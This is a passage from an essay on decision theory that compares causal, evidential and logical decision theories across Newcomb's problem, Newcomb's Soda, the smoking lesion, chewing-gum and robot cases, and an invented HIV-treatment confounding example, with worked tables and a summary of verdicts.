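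An evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. If she could commit to a flavour before drinking anything, her commitment would not be evidence about which soda the algorithm will assign, so vanilla would be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent is the one whose answer depends on when she commits.

| | Commits beforehand | Chooses at the time |
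|---|---|---|
| CDT, Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT, Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| CDT, Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| EDT, Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate |

Yudkowsky counts both reversals as faults, because the same act earns you the same money no matter when you decide on it. An agent who follows his timeless decision theory takes one box and eats vanilla at either time.

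He also tried the two problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Nozick had suggested in 1993 that people weigh causal and evidential value together, so that the million outweighs the thousand in Newcomb's problem, while causal value decides the medical cases because the stakes are smaller. That can't explain the three friends' choices, because the soda problem offers the same million. Four people prove little, but their answers are a reason not to assume that everyone who takes one box is following EDT.

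*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* recommends chocolate on the assumption that earlier subjects knew as much as you do. The essay argues that you are a subject in the trial yourself, and that nothing in the story suggests only you were told about the link. If the others had not known about it, the essay would recommend vanilla.

A commenter answered that the correlation itself shows the other subjects weren't reasoning like this. People who follow a decision theory they held before the trial would all pick the same flavour, whichever soda they had drunk. The essay's author replied that the soda might influence which theory seems convincing, drawing people who drank the vanilla soda to causal arguments and the rest to evidential ones. A footnote by Yudkowsky makes this less far-fetched. He remarked that people are so good at rationalising what they want that a 90 percent correlation wouldn't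 surprise him. A subject with a hidden taste for vanilla could argue herself into CDT without realising that her taste was the reason. The commenter's point still holds for anyone who chose a theory before drinking the soda and sticks to it.

The essay's answer to the argument about commitment is less convincing. The essay claims that if all subjects had committed in advance and the 90 percent figure still held, an evidential agent should commit to chocolate. But a soda can't influence an earlier commitment, and the algorithm ignores commitments when it assigns the sodas, so in a reasonably large trial the figure would fall to about 50 percent.

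### What happens if the studies count as simulations

Oesterheld worried that an agent whose theory treats studies as simulations of the agent would have to give up gum and cigarettes. We can test the strongest form of this worry with a study that includes many people who run your procedure. Of the 1,000 subjects, 500 carry CGTA. 100 carriers and 100 non-carriers run your procedure on information that matches yours. Among the rest, 360 of the 400 carriers and 40 of the 400 non-carriers chew gum.

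| | Your procedure chews | Your procedure abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers among chewers | 460 of 600 (77%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Carriers among abstainers | 40 of 400 (10%) | 140 of 600 (23%) |
| Carriers in total | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 499.8 | 512.8 |

Changing the procedure's output changes the behaviour of 200 people and most of the percentages that the researchers would publish, but not the number of carriers. If the 200 abstain, 13 more of them die because they lose the gum's protection. Chewing is therefore the right choice under a theory that counts them all as simulations of you, and the case for it is stronger than under a theory that includes only the effect on your own throat.

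You might still worry that the gene has shaped your procedure, so that everyone who runs it is a carrier. In that case all 200 have CGTA whether or not they chew gum, and 20 more of them would die if they all abstained, because gum helps carriers most.

The result is the same in the smoking lesion case. Setting your procedure's output to "abstain" would reduce the number of smokers in the study, but everybody with the lesion would still have it, and the people who share your procedure would lose the pleasure of smoking. In the soda trial, the algorithm would still hand out the same number of chocolate sodas, and in the robot case, the hunter would still work from the same list. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore count more people as running an agent's function and still conclude that she should smoke.

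Oesterheld's worry would come true only if somebody acted on the study's results. Suppose an insurer reads the study and raises premiums for carriers of whichever gene is correlated with chewing gum. Your decision procedure's output might then affect which gene the insurer picks, and you would have to weigh the higher premium against the benefit to your throat. Even then, abstaining would save you money but wouldn't prevent an abscess.

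### How far medical cases resemble Newcomb's problem

The smoking lesion most closely resembles Newcomb's problem when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and that nobody without it does either of these things. Every smoker then gets a small pleasure and suffers a terrible loss, just as every two-boxer facing a perfect predictor gets $1,000 and misses the million. Abstainers and one-boxers give up the small gain and avoid the large loss. If the record of outcomes is a good enough reason to leave the $1,000, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also be a good enough reason not to smoke.

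*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues against CDT by imagining that the soda predicts your choice of ice cream more and more reliably. If the flavours match 999,999 times in a million, someone who played a million games and always ate chocolate would win almost $1 trillion by the essay's calculation, while someone who always ate vanilla would win about $1 billion. If the flavours always matched, eating vanilla would seem absurd. The essay then asks why someone who would switch to chocolate in that case wouldn't also switch if the match fell short of perfect by an amount too small to measure.

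These totals ignore the random assignment. Over a million games, the algorithm gives you the chocolate soda about 500,000 times. If you ate chocolate in every game, you would win about $500 billion, and if you ate vanilla in every game, you would win about $501 billion. If the flavours still matched perfectly, you would resolve to eat chocolate every time but find yourself eating vanilla in about half of the games.

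The lesion has the same limit. When half the population is born with it and the correlation is perfect, only half the population can abstain, however persuasive the case for abstaining. A predictor that simulates its players has no such limit, and it would fill every box if everyone decided to take one box. This seems to be the most important difference between the two kinds of problem. This difference doesn't refute an evidential agent, who is choosing once and hopes to learn that she is in the half without the lesion. But she can't defend abstaining as a policy that would leave people healthier if everyone adopted it.

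It is also easier to imagine breaking the link between the hidden condition and the act when the condition is a lesion than when a predictor has scanned your whole brain. If the lesion lies outside the part of the brain that reasons, and affects it by releasing a hormone, you can imagine the hormone failing to arrive one morning. You don't smoke, but the lesion is still there and still causes cancer, so this is recognisably the same problem. To imagine yourself choosing differently while the scanned brain stays the same, you would have to add something like a chip that overrides the brain's decision, and the prediction would then no longer be about the thing that made the choice.

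This may explain why people hold the lesion fixed when they imagine not smoking, but let the prediction vary when they imagine taking one box. The explanation is weaker the more directly the lesion affects your reasoning. If the lesion determines which arguments you find persuasive, as the two-boxing gene might, you can't remove its influence and be sure that the same person is still choosing. Even then, the process that turns the lesion into a tumour doesn't depend on the conclusion of your reasoning, whereas the result of a simulation does.

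### HIV drugs and sicker patients

In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein used his Coin Flip Creation problem to argue that the evidential answer is also correct in medical cases. A commenter asked whether he had considered what this would mean for actual patients, who would have to choose treatments by confounded correlations (those that come at least partly from a common cause) instead of by what the treatments do. The commenter also thought that if one may declare one-boxing correct and judge theories by whether they agree, one may equally declare the causal answer correct in the medical cases and reject EDT. The commenter wanted to see EDT do better for patients in a case without Omega.

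In a separate LessWrong debate, a critic of EDT proposed a real treatment as a test case. Doctors tended to give HAART, a combination of HIV drugs, to sicker patients. Patients who received it therefore died more often than those who didn't, even though the drugs helped them. Someone following a theory that only compared the two death rates would withhold the treatment.

The critic's version is harder than it sounds, because patients could receive the drugs twice, with a health check in between. Researchers assign the first course at random, but doctors decide who gets the second after seeing the result of the check. In an invented trial, half the patients get the first course, which raises the share in good health at the check from 40 to 80 percent. Doctors then give the second course to 10 percent of patients in good health and 90 percent of those in poor health.

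| Health at the check | Deaths with second course | Deaths without second course |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 10% |
| Poor | 30% | 50% |

Among patients who happened to receive both courses, 22 percent die. Among those who received neither, 16 percent die, so the drugs look harmful. But if doctors gave both courses to everybody, the death rate would be

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

and if they gave neither to anybody, it would be

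0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%

The obvious correction, comparing patients whose health was the same at the check, gives the right advice about the second course but hides the main benefit of the first, which works by improving the patient's health before the check. It can also make the drugs look worse than they are, because patients who were in good health without the first course probably had a stronger constitution to begin with than treated patients in equally good health. According to the critic, even researchers in causal inference got such cases wrong until the late 1980s.

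A defender of EDT replied that an evidential agent conditions on everything she knows when she acts. At the check, she knows the patient's result, and nothing else about the patient influences her choice, so her decision gives her no further evidence about the patient's health. She compares a death rate of 5 percent with one of 10, or 30 with 50, depending on the result, and gives the drugs. At the start, she knows only that she hasn't yet examined anyone. She will give the second course later either way, so she expects 10 percent of patients to die if she gives the first and 20 percent if she doesn't. She therefore gives both courses, as a causal agent would.

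The critic thought this defence brought in CDT without acknowledging it. He said that textbook definitions of EDT include only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, not confounders or common causes. Another participant compared the defence to a painter who claims he can get yellow by mixing red and white, but keeps a tube of yellow to sharpen it up.

The complaint is fair about method, since a person needs causal knowledge of how the doctors decided before she can tell which frequencies apply to her. But she can use that knowledge under EDT, where the relevant probability is that of death given that she, knowing what she knows, prescribes the drugs. This is different from the death rate among patients whose doctors prescribed for other reasons, and choosing between the two is the reference class problem again.

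The reply works because the patient's file records the confounder. Nobody has measured CGTA in the gum chewer, and the robots can't look up their own values, so in those cases an evidential agent can't condition on the hidden cause and has to decide whether it is still influencing her. A patient choosing her own HIV treatment is an intermediate case. She can feel how ill she is, and her illness probably influences her choice mostly through that feeling.

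### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "informed" subjects are people who knew about the correlation and whose choices still followed the hidden condition. The last column covers the timeless, updateless and functional decision theories.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Logical theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a simulation | Both boxes, unless you may be the simulation and care about the real player | One box | One box |
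| Two-boxing gene, chosen in advance, informed subjects | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Two-boxing gene, chosen from a study that your procedure's output decides | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Chewing gum, subjects unaware of CGTA | Chew | Chew, if you expect a gap below about 8 points | Chew |
| Chewing gum, informed subjects | Chew | Abstain | Chew |
| Smoking lesion that works through enjoyment | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
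| Smoke-loving robots | Smoke | Almost never smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's Soda, subjects unaware of the link | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Newcomb's Soda, informed subjects | Vanilla | Chocolate | Vanilla |
| HIV drugs, patient's health known | Treat | Treat | Treat |
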